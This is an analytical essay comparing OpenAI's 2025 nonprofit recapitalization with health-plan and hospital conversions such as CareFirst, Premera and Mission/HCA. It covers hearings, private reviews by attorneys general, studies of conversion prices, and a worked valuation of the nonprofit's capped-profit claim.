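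Public hearings on California health-plan deals then became customary. When the state was about to let another insurer, Anthem, buy WellPoint in 2004 without one, the Los Angeles Times' *No Hearing on HMO Acquisition* said the state was ignoring "nearly a decade of practice". Earlier regulators had held such hearings by choice. State law did not require one for the Anthem merger, according to KFF Health News' *WellPoint Health Networks Executives To Receive at Least $147M in Payments*.

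### CareFirst in Maryland

CareFirst, which ran the Blue Cross plans of Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia, applied in January 2002 to become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.37 billion. Foundations would receive the whole purchase price, so if it was too low, they would lose the difference. Steven Larsen, Maryland's insurance commissioner, had to decide whether the sale was in the public interest.

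Larsen's agency hired the investment firm Blackstone to value CareFirst. Blackstone's preliminary report, from August 2002, valued the company at $1.35 billion to $2.25 billion, according to a copy of Blackstone's later *Maryland Insurance Administration Valuation Report on CareFirst*. WellPoint's offer was just inside the bottom of that range, $430 million below the middle. A bank writing a fairness opinion could still have used the same figures to endorse the price. Blackstone narrowed its estimate in testimony and issued its final report in February 2003.

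The agency also commissioned a consultant's report on executive pay. It posted the report online with CareFirst's reply in November 2002, almost four months before the decision, so readers could compare the two (ThinkAdvisor, *Maryland Regulators Post CareFirst Report, Response*, 2002). The severance payments at issue came to $117 million, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Big Fish Gets Away But WellPoint Is Still Set on Growing*.

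On March 5, 2003, Larsen rejected the sale and published a 250-page report. According to a summary from the Maryland General Assembly, he found that the auction was flawed and did not produce fair market value, and that the original merger bonuses broke the conversion law's rules against private enrichment. Two bidders had offered the same final price, and Larsen thought the auction was designed to produce a tie. A tie shifted the competition to other terms, such as bonuses and the managers' future jobs (ThinkAdvisor's *Maryland Rejects CareFirst-WellPoint Deal* (2003)).

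An appraisal could show that the price was low. Larsen also explained why the people selling the company had not pushed for more, which an appraisal alone might have missed. OpenAI's case has no known equivalent of those bonuses, but critics have similar worries about directors and employees who stood to gain from the recapitalization. A published investigation could have tested those worries.

Larsen was willing to use private talks. According to ThinkAdvisor, his decision followed 14 months of negotiations with Maryland regulators. During the talks, the company revised its bonuses and his agency published expert reports, but they ended without a deal.

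Maryland's legislature restated the findings in a law that required CareFirst to replace 10 of its 12 Maryland directors, regulated executive pay and banned attempts to convert for five years. A later settlement cut the number of directors to five, according to KFF Health News' *Judge Approves Agreement Allowing CareFirst To Continue To Use Blue Cross*. Because the sale failed, no foundation received the $1.37 billion, and the public's benefit depended on whether CareFirst behaved more like a charity afterwards.

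In November 1999, Delaware's insurance department held two days of hearings on CareFirst's plan to take in the state's Blue Cross insurer. The hearing officer issued findings and recommended a "snapshot" valuation, a record of the insurer's value at that time, so that officials could protect its charitable assets in a later conversion. Community Catalyst reported that the insurance commissioner adopted many of her recommendations and gave the attorney general clearer oversight of future deals. Delaware had therefore used hearings and findings to protect a nonprofit's assets more than 25 years before OpenAI's recapitalization, although its insurance regulator ran the process rather than its attorney general.

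### Premera in Washington State

Premera Blue Cross, Washington State's largest health insurer, announced in May 2002 that it wanted to become a for-profit company. Mike Kreidler, the state's insurance commissioner, let more than two dozen people and organizations take part as intervenors, outsiders with some of the rights of a party to the case. They could obtain documents, present evidence and question witnesses. To keep the case manageable, he sorted them into five groups and made each group appoint a lead lawyer.

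Kreidler's office released seven expert reports in November 2003. The consultants concluded that the conversion could raise premiums and reduce coverage, and the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers criticized many of Premera's executive pay practices. Premera quickly published reports in which its own experts disputed many of the findings (The Seattle Times' *High pay of Premera executives questioned* (2003)).

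Premera and the commissioner's staff kept bargaining after the reports were published. Premera asked for more time to discuss the reports with the commissioner, and his staff agreed, although a coalition of hospitals and other critics opposed the delay, according to HeraldNet's *Ruling delayed for conversion of Premera*. The Washington Court of Appeals' 2006 decision in *Premera v. Kreidler* records that the company and the staff met and settled various issues, and that Premera filed an amended plan in February 2004. Outsiders could then compare the new plan with the published criticism of the old one.

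Kreidler presided over a formal hearing for about two weeks in May 2004. He also held two rounds of public hearings around the state and accepted written comments. In July he rejected the plan in a 58-page ruling, finding that premiums might rise too much, especially in eastern Washington, and that the new foundations would not receive the full fair value of Premera that the law required (The Seattle Times' *State rejects Premera Blue Cross' for-profit plan* (2004)).

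He also dismissed the executives' assurances that Premera would keep its headquarters in Mountlake Terrace. Bonta took OpenAI's promise to stay in California more seriously, but he had obtained it in a signed agreement.

The experts had warned about premiums six months before the formal hearing, so their work probably influenced the ruling more than any single witness did. The hearing still gave Premera a chance to challenge the experts under oath, but it was expensive and slow. The whole process took about two years, and OpenAI could not have completed it between its reversal in May 2025 and SoftBank's deadline that December.

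Written findings also allowed a court to check the decision. Premera appealed, arguing among other things that Kreidler should not have applied a fair market value test. Three judges unanimously upheld him and agreed that the plan was "unfair and unreasonable to subscribers", according to the Tacoma Daily Index's *Appeals court rejects Premera appeal*. An official who fears being overruled might still see a risk in publishing reasons.

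### Blue Shield's purchase of Care1st

In December 2014 Blue Shield of California, a nonprofit insurer, announced that it would buy Care1st for $1.2 billion. Care1st was a health plan mainly for people on Medi-Cal, California's program for patients with low incomes. Blue Shield was not converting, but consumer groups argued that some of its $4.2 billion in reserves belonged to a charitable trust, which might limit how the insurer could spend that money.

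Shelley Rouillard, director of California's Department of Managed Health Care, held a hearing on June 8, 2015, at the request of several consumer groups. As the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Shield’s proposed acquisition of Care1st faces tough scrutiny* (2015) reports, Blue Shield's chief executive, Paul Markovich, testified that the company "is not and never was a public charity". He said it served its policyholders and had no obligation to the wider public.

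Michael Johnson, Blue Shield's former public policy director, told Rouillard that the company was contradicting itself. He said it had told tax officials that it could not give its assets to private people if it dissolved, but had said at the hearing that its policyholders would receive them. Blue Shield denied any inconsistency, but the Los Angeles Times later reviewed a 2013 letter in which the company's lawyers had taken the position Johnson described.

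Rouillard approved the purchase in October, accepting Blue Shield's argument that none of its assets belonged to a charitable trust. The company promised $200 million for health care projects and charity over ten years and gave up its claim to an exemption from state income tax. It also agreed to stop making misleading or inconsistent statements to the department, according to *Blue Shield’s Deal With Regulators On $1.2-Billion Acquisition Draws Fire*, a Los Angeles Times report posted on the site of Consumer Watchdog, a critic.

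That promise addresses the complaint Johnson had made in public. Rouillard said her staff had also spent much time and energy sorting out the company's conflicting claims, so they might have found the contradiction without him. Still, Johnson, a former insider, had put it on record before the official who would decide. OpenAI's letter of May 15 was unpublished, so nobody had the same chance to point out any contradictions in it.

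The hearing had less effect on the final terms, because Rouillard negotiated them afterward. One term committed Blue Shield to give its foundation, or another approved charity, at least $14 million a year for ten years, which accounted for $140 million of the $200 million total. Blue Shield had usually given its foundation about $30 million a year, or $300 million over a decade. If it dropped to the minimum, it would give $160 million less over the decade, and the whole $200 million package would be worth less than its usual giving to the foundation.

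Blue Shield soon claimed the right to cut its giving by half. The Greenlining Institute (2016), an advocacy group, called this "even more puzzling" given the dispute over the company's nonprofit mission. Rouillard had already written to Markovich about "confusion" over the clause. In her letter, the California Department of Managed Health Care's *Charitable Contribution Obligations in Undertaking 21* (2015), she said she had expected total contributions to rise, but she left anything above the minimum to the company's board. If Rouillard had published a draft before she signed, one of the groups at the hearing might well have spotted the problem.

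She also published no explanation of her ruling on the charitable trust, though critics had argued the question at a public hearing. Johnson asked repeatedly for an explanation over three months and then posted an open letter, Make It Right's *Why won’t CA regulator explain Blue Shield charitable trust ruling?* He estimated from the price of Care1st that Blue Shield was worth at least $11 billion, and he wanted to know whether its directors could now sell it without setting aside anything for the public.

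### How OpenAI differs

Bell argues that the conversions of the 1990s established that a nonprofit's assets belong to the public and need independent governance. The main differences between those conversions and OpenAI's restructuring affect how far this argument applies to OpenAI.

| Question | Health-plan conversions | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of deal was it? | Mostly a sale or full conversion; Care1st was a purchase by a nonprofit | An exchange of the nonprofit's rights for shares |
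| Who was to hold the charity's money? | New foundations, separate from the insurer | The same nonprofit, whose directors almost all sat on the company's board |
| Who controlled the business afterwards? | Shareholders and managers | The nonprofit, through its power to appoint directors and its safety committee |
| How could outsiders judge the price? | Rival bids for Health Net; WellPoint's listed stock | No listed stock, and one disputed bid from Musk |
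| What could the official do? | Refuse approval | Sue to block the deal |
| What else did the official weigh? | Premiums and access to care | Safety and control of AI |
| Must the charity spend a minimum each year? | 5% of assets for the two Blue Cross foundations | No, because it is legally a public charity |

Some of these differences favor OpenAI. The nonprofit gave up less control than the insurers did, so the company arguably owed it less. The nonprofit can also use its position to influence AI development, which a separate foundation with the same money could not do. Taylor has defended the close connection between the two by saying that the nonprofit's stake gains value as the company succeeds. The foundations that held Health Net and WellPoint stock gained in the same way.

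Without a market price, outside scrutiny is more useful in OpenAI's case but also more difficult. Health Net's critics could compare its price with its profits, and WellPoint's critics could check its share price. An appraiser of the nonprofit's claim on OpenAI's profits above the cap would have had to work from documents that outsiders had not seen.

The rejections of CareFirst and Premera are weaker precedents for the OpenAI review than the California cases, because Larsen and Kreidler could stop a deal by withholding approval and Kreidler relied partly on the risk to people who bought insurance. A public report as critical as Larsen's might have helped Jennings and Bonta in court, but it would not have stopped the deal by itself.

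The closest parallel to OpenAI's recapitalization is the first Blue Cross restructuring, in 1992, when the nonprofit survived, kept a large stake in the company, WellPoint, and said it had not converted. The nonprofit held 80% of WellPoint's stock, about three times OpenAI's 26%, and the regulator approved the deal without obtaining anything for charity. His successor, Mendoza, reopened the question eight months later and eventually won the whole stake for the public. He could do this partly because WellPoint still needed the department's approval for later deals. To reopen OpenAI's financial terms, Bonta would probably need evidence that the company had misled him or that the deal had broken the law.

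## Privately negotiated reviews and statistical studies of conversions

The best-known health-plan cases are a biased sample. People still cite Health Net and Blue Cross of California because officials resisted a weak offer and charities ended up with far more money. Hearings that achieved little and private reviews that worked are easier to forget. A less selective test requires a case similar to OpenAI's that already has several years of results, and studies that each cover many sales.

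### Mission Health and HCA

Mission Health, a nonprofit hospital system in Asheville, North Carolina, agreed in 2018 to sell itself to HCA Healthcare, the world's largest for-profit hospital chain. HCA paid $1.5 billion, which went to a new conversion foundation, the Dogwood Health Trust. Josh Stein, then the state's attorney general, negotiated changes to the deal in private and announced on January 16, 2019, that he would not object.

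The fullest account is by Mark Hall, a health law scholar at Wake Forest University. *Lessons Learned from HCA's Purchase of Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina* (Hall, 2025) draws on financial data, documents and interviews with 50 people. Hall's funder also supports a law firm that is suing HCA, and a Mission spokesperson has criticized the study over this connection, as Jones reported for North Carolina Health News. Hall says the funder had no input into the research.

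Stein's legal position was much like that of Bonta and Jennings. His office explained in a later court complaint that state law let him check that the price was fair and that the charitable assets would keep serving a charitable purpose (North Carolina Department of Justice, 2023). The office called this a "limited review" in its fact sheet, *Attorney General Josh Stein Sues HCA* (2023).

The review took about eight months. Stein's staff read thousands of pages, sent written questions to Mission, HCA and Dogwood, and hired an outside expert to advise on the price. The North Carolina Department of Justice ended the review by writing in a letter that it did not object, on condition that the parties signed an amended purchase agreement. Jones counted 15 conditions that Stein had demanded.

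Stein published more about his negotiations than Bonta or Jennings did. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Key terms before and after Attorney General's Office negotiations* prints samples of the old and new wording side by side. For example, HCA had offered to keep certain services at local hospitals for five years, and the final agreement required ten. The new list of services was also much more specific. A similar table for OpenAI would have shown which of its promises the company had already offered in May 2025.

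As in the OpenAI case, the public had no draft to comment on while Stein was negotiating. He revealed the new terms at a surprise press conference after months of "extensive negotiations", according to Mountain Xpress. Outsiders could praise or criticize the terms only after that announcement.

### How Stein tested the price

Stein's expert, the consulting firm Stout, reviewed financial statements from Mission and HCA. Becker's Hospital Review's *HCA's $1.5B acquisition of Mission moves forward* reports that Stout concluded the price "is fair, from a financial point of view". Paragraph 22 of the California memorandum uses almost the same phrase, but in North Carolina the public knew that Stout had reached the conclusion and that it worked for the state.

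Stout gave a fairness opinion, which did not determine whether another buyer would have paid more. Mission had not held an auction. Its board invited proposals only from HCA and Novant Health, a nonprofit system in the state, and Novant offered a similar price.

In an internal document of October 30, 2018, Jennifer Harrod, who led the investigation for Stein's office, wrote that the office had "great concerns" about the board's selection of HCA. She wrote that Mission's chief executive, Ron Paulus, had coached HCA on its presentation to the board. Mission's consultant, Phil Green, had also not told the board about an earlier business relationship with HCA. In a memo obtained by Asheville Watchdog, a local news site, the state's investigator noted that Green was the only outside adviser when Mission decided against an auction. Hall cautions that several of these points are disputed.

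Stein made the board deliberate again, and it unanimously confirmed its choice. Hall writes that the concerns about the board's process also led Stein to require stronger commitments from HCA. Stein therefore used a weakness found in the private review to improve the deal.

The public first saw Harrod's document when Stein's office released more than 6,000 records in partial response to requests Asheville Watchdog had filed over two years. Lewis and Kestin, who reported on the records, quoted Green's reply that the attorney general had not objected after an extensive review. Green used that decision as evidence that the process had been sound, although the reviewers had privately doubted it.

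If Stein had published these concerns in 2018, Novant or another hospital system might have made a new offer. Stein could have issued findings on whether the board had run a fair process while keeping Harrod's document private, which would have addressed the objection that investigators write less frankly when they expect publication.

### What the negotiated terms left out

Before the sale, local leaders repeatedly asked Mission officials how HCA would make money from a hospital that said it was struggling. The officials answered that HCA would buy supplies more cheaply and cut duplicate office jobs. Mission's chair wrote publicly that HCA's clinical staffing was "very similar" to Mission's.

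Hall found that HCA raised profits mainly by cutting patient-care staff. Mission had employed more of these staff per patient than the average of 11 similar hospitals, but fell to the bottom of their range. Its annual profits later rose to more than $100 million, several times their level before the sale. The purchase agreement contained no commitments on staffing or quality of care. Hall notes that such commitments are rare, partly because it is hard to agree on how to measure either.

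This is awkward evidence for both sides. Stein's negotiators missed the problem that came to matter most, but public discussion did not solve it. Outsiders asked the right question, but nobody had to answer it with documents. HCA had given the board projections of its cost savings. A hearing where independent experts could question those projections might have achieved more than the public discussion did, though HCA could have asked to keep the figures secret.

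A fair price would not have protected patients from these cuts. North Carolina had limited Mission's costs and profits for two decades because a merger had given Mission a local monopoly, but the state lifted those limits in 2016. Hall's sources said that HCA would have been much less interested in buying Mission if the limits had still applied. A buyer may pay a charity more because it expects to be free to pursue profits in ways that harm the public. OpenAI's nonprofit faced a similar conflict, since the profit caps were meant to serve its mission but removing them could make its shares more valuable.

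Broader research suggests that Mission's experience was not unique. In *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024) used changes in state conversion laws to estimate how for-profit status affects hospitals. They found that it reduced spending on emergency rooms and on patients covered by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Emergency visits then rose at nonprofit hospitals near the converted ones.

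### The lawsuit over Mission's terms

Stein sued HCA on December 14, 2023, almost five years after he had declined to object. He alleged that the company had broken its promises on emergency and cancer care.

HCA had already rejected the complaint about cancer care in a letter that July, writing that Mission had 39 credentialed cancer physicians, compared with 40 when HCA bought it (HCA Healthcare, 2023). The number had fallen from 21 to 17 in hematology and oncology and from 6 to 4 in gynecologic oncology, but increases in radiation and surgical oncology mostly offset those losses. Hall reports that essentially all of Mission's medical oncologists left. Both accounts could be true if some doctors kept their credentials but rarely worked there. This kind of disagreement over how to measure a service makes a promise to provide it hard to enforce.

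HCA denied the core of Stein's allegations, and when Hall published his report in January 2025, the company still insisted it was complying. Hall saw recent signs of improvement, which he attributed to the lawsuit and to a federal threat to suspend Mission from Medicare and Medicaid. Regulators had cited nine instances in which emergency patients were in "immediate jeopardy". Most of the hospital's overall quality ratings had not fallen sharply, but those based on patients' experience had.

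Private bargaining gave Stein written promises that he could sue to enforce, but enforcement was slower and less certain than the negotiation. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Timeline of Attorney General Josh Stein's Oversight of HCA Healthcare* (2023) records that patients' concerns about cancer care reached him well before he sued. He also opposed HCA outside the agreement, successfully fighting its application for more hospital beds and supporting plaintiffs in two antitrust cases, according to the department's *Attorney General Josh Stein Works for Quality Health Care*.

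An independent monitor, Gibbins Advisors, was supposed to check HCA's compliance. In June 2023 Stein's office at the North Carolina Department of Justice complained to the firm that their quarterly meetings were "scheduled casually" and sometimes did not happen. The office, which had negotiated the terms in private, also wanted the public's help in monitoring them and urged Gibbins to hold announced meetings with the general public twice a year. California's agreement with OpenAI also depends on regular private meetings, and Bonta's successors could likewise find them held irregularly or missed.

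### Fourteen sales in a federal report

One hospital sale can show how a private review works, but not how often private sales go wrong. *Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (1997), a report by Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, examined 14 hospital conversions in six states, most of them completed between 1994 and 1996. Investigators hand-picked the cases from lists supplied by three for-profit chains. The agency warned that its results could not be generalized, although the sample included many sales that had attracted little national attention.

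Nine of the 14 hospitals held no public hearing or forum before converting. The other five held meetings to inform people but did not ask the community to approve the deal. Officials at one of the five, Arlington Hospital in Virginia, reported holding 30 to 35 meetings. Attorneys general reviewed nine conversions, and Virginia's office refused to tell the federal investigators what it had examined or concluded.

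Confidentiality also limited the GAO's investigation. In most cases neither side would provide the complete contract or documents supporting the valuation because of confidentiality agreements, officials said. Eight hospitals disclosed an estimate of their value, but only four supplied supporting documents. The GAO did not determine whether any hospital had sold for fair market value.

Its figures still allow a rough comparison. The next table lists each disclosed estimate with the purchase price and the percentage by which the price was above or below the estimate. Where the hospital gave a range, the percentage is based on the midpoint.

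| Hospital | Estimate, millions | Price, millions | Difference | Public meetings beforehand | More than one bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Randolph | $37 | $53.0 | +43% | Yes | No |
| Carolinas | $55–60 | $77.5 | +35% | No | Yes |
| Tulane | $120–135 | $165.0 | +29% | No | No |
| Hilton Head | $19–30 | $31.3 | +28% | Yes | Yes |
| The Retreat | $14 | $17.0 | +21% | No | Yes |
| Good Samaritan | $140–160 | $176.5 | +18% | No | Yes |
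| Mary Black | $56 | $61.4 | +10% | No | Yes |
| Mercy Baptist | $188–267 | $212.3 | −7% | No | Yes |

The two hospitals that held meetings sold for an average of 36% above their estimates, compared with 18% for the other six. Eight sales are far too few to show that the meetings caused the difference. Two experts who reviewed the GAO's draft also warned that such estimates may not reflect fair market value, so a low estimate could make an ordinary price look high. At most, there is no evidence in these figures that public meetings lowered prices.

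Two of the outside reviewers had worried about that possibility, saying public participation could reduce the value of the hospital being sold or expose trade secrets. One of them preferred oversight by an attorney general with an independent valuation, which is close to the process Jennings described in Delaware if Moelis's work included a valuation. The reviewers gave an expert opinion, but the report contains no example of a hearing that lowered a price.

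The GAO found examples of attorneys general protecting charities without a conversion statute. In Tennessee, the foundation created by the sale of Goodlark Regional Medical Center had agreed to buy a nuclear laboratory for the hospital's new for-profit owner. The attorney general prohibited the purchase as a conflict of interest. In California, the attorney general accepted the sale price of the Good Samaritan hospital system but negotiated a compromise on how to spend the proceeds.

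### What share prices and sale prices can show

Economists can look for underpriced charities in the stock market. If a listed company buys a hospital for less than it is worth, its own shares should rise when investors hear about the deal. Researchers first estimate how much the shares would have moved anyway:

expected return = α + β × market return

α is the stock's usual return when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly the stock moves with the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return.

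Suppose a buyer is worth $10 billion and pays $200 million for a nonprofit hospital. On the day of the announcement, the buyer's shares rise 0.5 percentage points more than expected, which adds $50 million to its value. Investors appear to think the hospital is worth $250 million to the buyer, so the charity might have been able to get up to $50 million more.

Such a jump has other possible explanations. The buyer may expect savings that no other owner could make, or more power to raise prices because it already owns a hospital nearby. Share prices also move for unrelated reasons, and an abnormal return of half a percent is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily changes. Researchers therefore average the returns over many purchases.

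Leone, Van Horn and Wedig (2005), in *Abnormal returns and the regulation of nonprofit hospital sales and conversions*, connect this method to state regulation. The relevant comparison is between buyers' abnormal returns before and after states began regulating nonprofit hospital sales. If those returns fell, charities may have started to receive more of their hospitals' value. But returns could also have fallen because regulation drove away the buyers who expected the biggest bargains.

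A study comparing prices before and after a state passed a conversion law cannot separate the effect of publicity from the effects of other requirements adopted at the same time. According to the GAO, 24 states and the District of Columbia had conversion laws by August 1997, and 16 of these 25 jurisdictions combined advance notice, official approval and either public disclosure or a hearing.

Gertler and Kuan (2004), in *Are Nonprofits Efficient?*, used data from an investment bank to study 135 hospital transactions from 1990 to 2000. After accounting for factors such as earnings, growth and debt, they found no difference between the prices for-profit buyers paid for nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. Without those adjustments, the buyers paid $1.27 for each dollar of assets when they bought for-profit hospitals and $0.58 when they bought nonprofit ones, a gap that by itself would look like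 strong evidence of underpricing.

Gertler and Kuan concluded that competition among buyers had protected the charities. They cited evidence that even two bidders can prevent a low price, and a case in which public scrutiny and the bidding war that followed raised a nonprofit's price fifteenfold. Their results weaken the claim that charities usually sell too cheaply without close public oversight. But they apply to an unusually active market, with 1,361 hospital sales between 1995 and 1999, and OpenAI's nonprofit had no comparable market.

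They also found that nonprofit sellers often gave nonprofit buyers a discount. A charity may reasonably accept less money from a buyer more likely to continue its work. OpenAI's nonprofit could make a similar argument, since it kept some control over the company. To assess that argument, an outsider would need to know how much money the nonprofit gave up and what its remaining control was worth.

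### Deals that never happened

Studies of completed sales leave out buyers who gave up or never made an offer. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025), in *Control Without Ownership*, looked for signs of them by comparing takeover rates across states. They scored each state's laws by whether a hospital acquisition needed approval from the attorney general, a court or another agency, then measured how much less often hospital systems acquired nonprofit hospitals than for-profit ones.

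In states with no approval requirement, the annual takeover rate for nonprofits was 1.1 percentage points lower. In states that required one form of approval, the gap was 3.7 points. Some other difference between the states might have caused this, but the result held when the researchers compared hospitals within regional markets that cross state lines.

Laws that required only advance notice had no significant effect on the number of takeovers, although they often give the state time to investigate, hold public hearings and issue findings. This result is the most relevant to OpenAI because neither Bonta nor Jennings had the power to withhold consent. It suggests that an official's veto deters buyers more than the prospect of scrutiny does. However, the study did not measure whether officials held hearings under these laws, and it did not cover the price or terms of takeovers.

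Financially weak nonprofit hospitals were more likely to close in states that required approval for takeovers, perhaps because buyers who might have rescued them stayed away. The rules also discouraged takeovers regardless of how well a hospital was doing or how many Medicaid patients it treated. If officials had mainly stopped harmful deals, the effect should have varied more with the hospital's condition, so the researchers suspect that many buyers avoided the process. They do not claim that the laws did more harm than good, since some of the takeovers that didn't happen might have hurt patients.

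The attorney general's party also affected how often for-profit systems bought hospitals. During the study period, the office changed parties 37 times across 25 states. Having a Democratic attorney general reduced a hospital's yearly chance of being bought by a for-profit system by 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. Because outcomes depend partly on who holds the office, written findings would help people distinguish legal requirements from the official's own preferences.

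Many offices would struggle to do more. Lewellen and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate that, in over half the states, fewer than four people in the attorney general's office oversaw all nonprofits. A formal hearing with many parties could take up most of a small office's time. Jennings avoided part of this problem by hiring outside lawyers and bankers, but their work still had to be organized and paid for.

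Private reviews can also be slow. Mission had hoped to complete its sale by January 1, 2019, but Stein's review pushed it past that date, according to Business North Carolina's *Attorney General Josh Stein approves $1.5 billion sale of Mission to HCA*. The OpenAI reviews took more than a year. Premera's hearing process took about two years, but California limits hospital reviews to 135 days, including time for a public meeting. A review's length therefore depends heavily on its deadline and on how much outsiders may contest, as well as on whether there is a hearing.

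## Whether outsiders can check that the nonprofit received fair value

The rights that OpenAI's nonprofit gave up in October 2025 had no market price. To judge whether the exchange was fair, an outsider has to value those rights from their terms, and OpenAI has disclosed only some of those terms.

### What the nonprofit gave up

The nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps came after the claims of investors and employees. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment. Public Citizen explained in its September 2024 letter that OpenAI negotiated the caps with each investor and expected to set lower ones in later rounds. The nonprofit also controlled the business through a wholly owned management company.

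In their May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers counted two stakes among the nonprofit's main charitable assets. One was the capped stake it had received in 2019, and the other was a "residual" stake, the claim on profits above everyone's caps.

In October 2024 Taylor said that any restructuring would ensure the nonprofit "receives full value for its current stake", according to Axios. By its own lawyers' account, OpenAI had to provide value for the nonprofit's claim above the caps, not only for the nonprofit's ordinary equity, which press reports put at about 2%.

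That claim could have ended up worth trillions of dollars or nothing. It would pay only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable and distributed the profits, and OpenAI had warned investors that it might reinvest all its cash flow. The claim resembled a call option, which pays off when a price rises above a set level and is otherwise worthless.

Outsiders don't know what that level was, but two figures indicate the scale. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites an estimate by the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine that the caps totaled about $272 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested. That target, about seven times the investment, is not necessarily Microsoft's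 cap, but it is far below the limit for the first investors.

### What the nonprofit received

The nonprofit held 26% of the new company's shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The $130 billion figure for the nonprofit's stake is 26% of investors' valuation of the whole company. It is a reasonable estimate of what the nonprofit received, but it doesn't show whether 26% was the right share.

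The fullest published description of the warrant is on OpenAI's web page *Our structure*. The nonprofit will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the amount will grow as the price rises further. The page gives neither the number of shares nor the set price.

To rise tenfold over 15 years, the share price would have to grow about 16.6% a year. Starting from a valuation of $500 billion, the company would have to reach about $5 trillion, or more if it issued new shares, because the test applies to the share price.

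The date on which the price is measured also matters. Not For Private Gain describes the condition as a tenfold rise over the next 15 years, but OpenAI's page refers to the price when the warrant expires. If the price rose twelvefold by the tenth year and then fell to eight times its starting level by the fifteenth, the nonprofit would apparently get nothing from the warrant under OpenAI's wording.

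It's also unclear what the nonprofit would have to pay for the shares. OpenAI describes a warrant as a right to buy shares at "a set price", and it uses the same phrase for the milestone. Suppose that price is $10 a share and the shares end at $20. The nonprofit gains $10 a share if it has to pay the $10, or $20 if $10 is only the trigger and the shares are free. The first reading fits OpenAI's description better, but only the contract could confirm it.

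The nonprofit gave up one option in exchange for ordinary shares and a second option, probably with a higher threshold. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the new option might also affect safety decisions, because a nonprofit that needs a tenfold rise by a deadline has a reason to favor speed over caution.

The nonprofit also kept its Class N voting shares, which are separate from its 26% stake. As Aguilar and Bracy point out, it could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. But other shareholders can now remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. A full valuation would have to price the control the nonprofit lost, while taking into account the control it kept.

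### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let C be the most that investors and employees could receive under the caps, and let V be the total value of the company. Under the old structure the nonprofit gets V − C if that is positive, and otherwise nothing. Under the new one it gets 0.26V. The two are equal when:

V − C = 0.26V, so V = C / 0.74

If C is $1 trillion, the nonprofit does better with the shares when the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and better with the old claim when it is worth more.

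Nobody knew in October 2025 what OpenAI would eventually be worth, so a valuer has to average over possible outcomes. Suppose the company has a 90% chance of being worth $0.5 trillion and a 10% chance of being worth $10 trillion. The old claim pays nothing in the first case and $9 trillion in the second, for an average of $0.90 trillion. The shares are worth $0.13 trillion in the first case and $2.6 trillion in the second, for an average of $0.377 trillion. On these assumptions, the nonprofit gave up more than twice what it received.

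The next table changes only the chance of the $10 trillion outcome.

| Chance that the company is worth $10 trillion | Average value of the old claim | Average value of the 26% stake | Better for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900 billion | $377 billion | Old claim |
| 5% | $450 billion | $254 billion | Old claim |
| 2% | $180 billion | $179 billion | About equal |
| 1% | $90 billion | $155 billion | New shares |

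The answer changes when the chance is about 2%. Two competent analysts could easily disagree about whether it was 1% or 5%, and neither could prove the other wrong. Not For Private Gain sensibly suggested valuing the old claim using the financial projections that OpenAI had shared with investors, so that OpenAI could not give the charity a more pessimistic forecast.

The total of the caps can matter even more than the odds. If C is $272 billion, as in the estimate Mowshowitz cites, the old claim is better in both outcomes. When the company is worth $500 billion, the old claim is worth $228 billion and the shares are worth $130 billion. For a 26% stake to match the old claim at that value, the caps would have to total $370 billion. OpenAI knew whether they did, and the two attorneys general could have found out.

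### What the example leaves out

The example treats money received in ten years as equal to money received today. Suppose instead that the low value is available now and the high value arrives in ten years. With a 10% chance of the high value and a 10% annual discount rate, the old claim is worth about $347 billion and the shares about $217 billion. At 20%, the shares are worth slightly more, at about $159 billion compared with $145 billion for the old claim. The nonprofit can also sell shares and spend the money early, an advantage that Not For Private Gain (2026) acknowledged.

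The caps might also have risen. A reader commenting on *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* refers to a plan to raise the 100-times cap by 20% a year from 2025, and calculates that it would have reached about 250 times by 2030 and 620 times by 2035. If all the caps in the example grew at that rate for ten years, their total would rise from $1 trillion to about $6.2 trillion. The old claim would then average $381 billion before discounting, almost the same as the shares.

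Future fundraising will probably shrink the nonprofit's percentage. When OpenAI announced its new agreement with Microsoft in October 2025, it said Microsoft held about 27% of the company and would have held 32.5% without recent funding rounds. A similar reduction would take the nonprofit from 26% to 21.6%. The nonprofit would lose less value than the drop in percentage suggests, because new money should also make the company more valuable. Under the old structure, new investors would have added their own capped claims, and the nonprofit would have received money only after those were paid.

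The example also leaves out the warrant. With a 10% chance of the $10 trillion outcome, the shares fall short of the old claim by $523 billion on average. The warrant pays nothing in the low case, so it would have to be worth about $5.2 trillion in the high case to close that gap. That is more than half the company, on top of the 26% stake. With a 3% chance, the warrant would need to be worth about $2.2 trillion, or 22% of the company. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's phrase "significant additional equity" whether either figure is realistic.

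### The argument that the caps held OpenAI back

OpenAI would reject the assumption made so far that its prospects are the same with and without the caps. Its lawyers told Bonta that the old structure had kept investors away. They also compared OpenAI with rivals that could spend far more freely, noting that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 on capital for its AI models and that Google had committed $75 billion to AI. If OpenAI fell behind these companies, a claim on its extraordinary profits might never pay anything.

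This defense could change the result. In the example, if OpenAI has a 10% chance of the $10 trillion outcome without the caps, the nonprofit's shares are worth $377 billion on average. The nonprofit gains from the exchange if keeping the caps would have cut that chance below about 4.2%, because its old claim would then have been worth less than the shares.

That would be a large effect. SoftBank's conditional $20 billion supports OpenAI's account, but critics doubt that OpenAI had trouble raising money, so the public evidence is mixed. Investors' written reasons for declining, or offers from the same investor with and without a cap, would be better evidence. OpenAI may have shown such documents to the two states.

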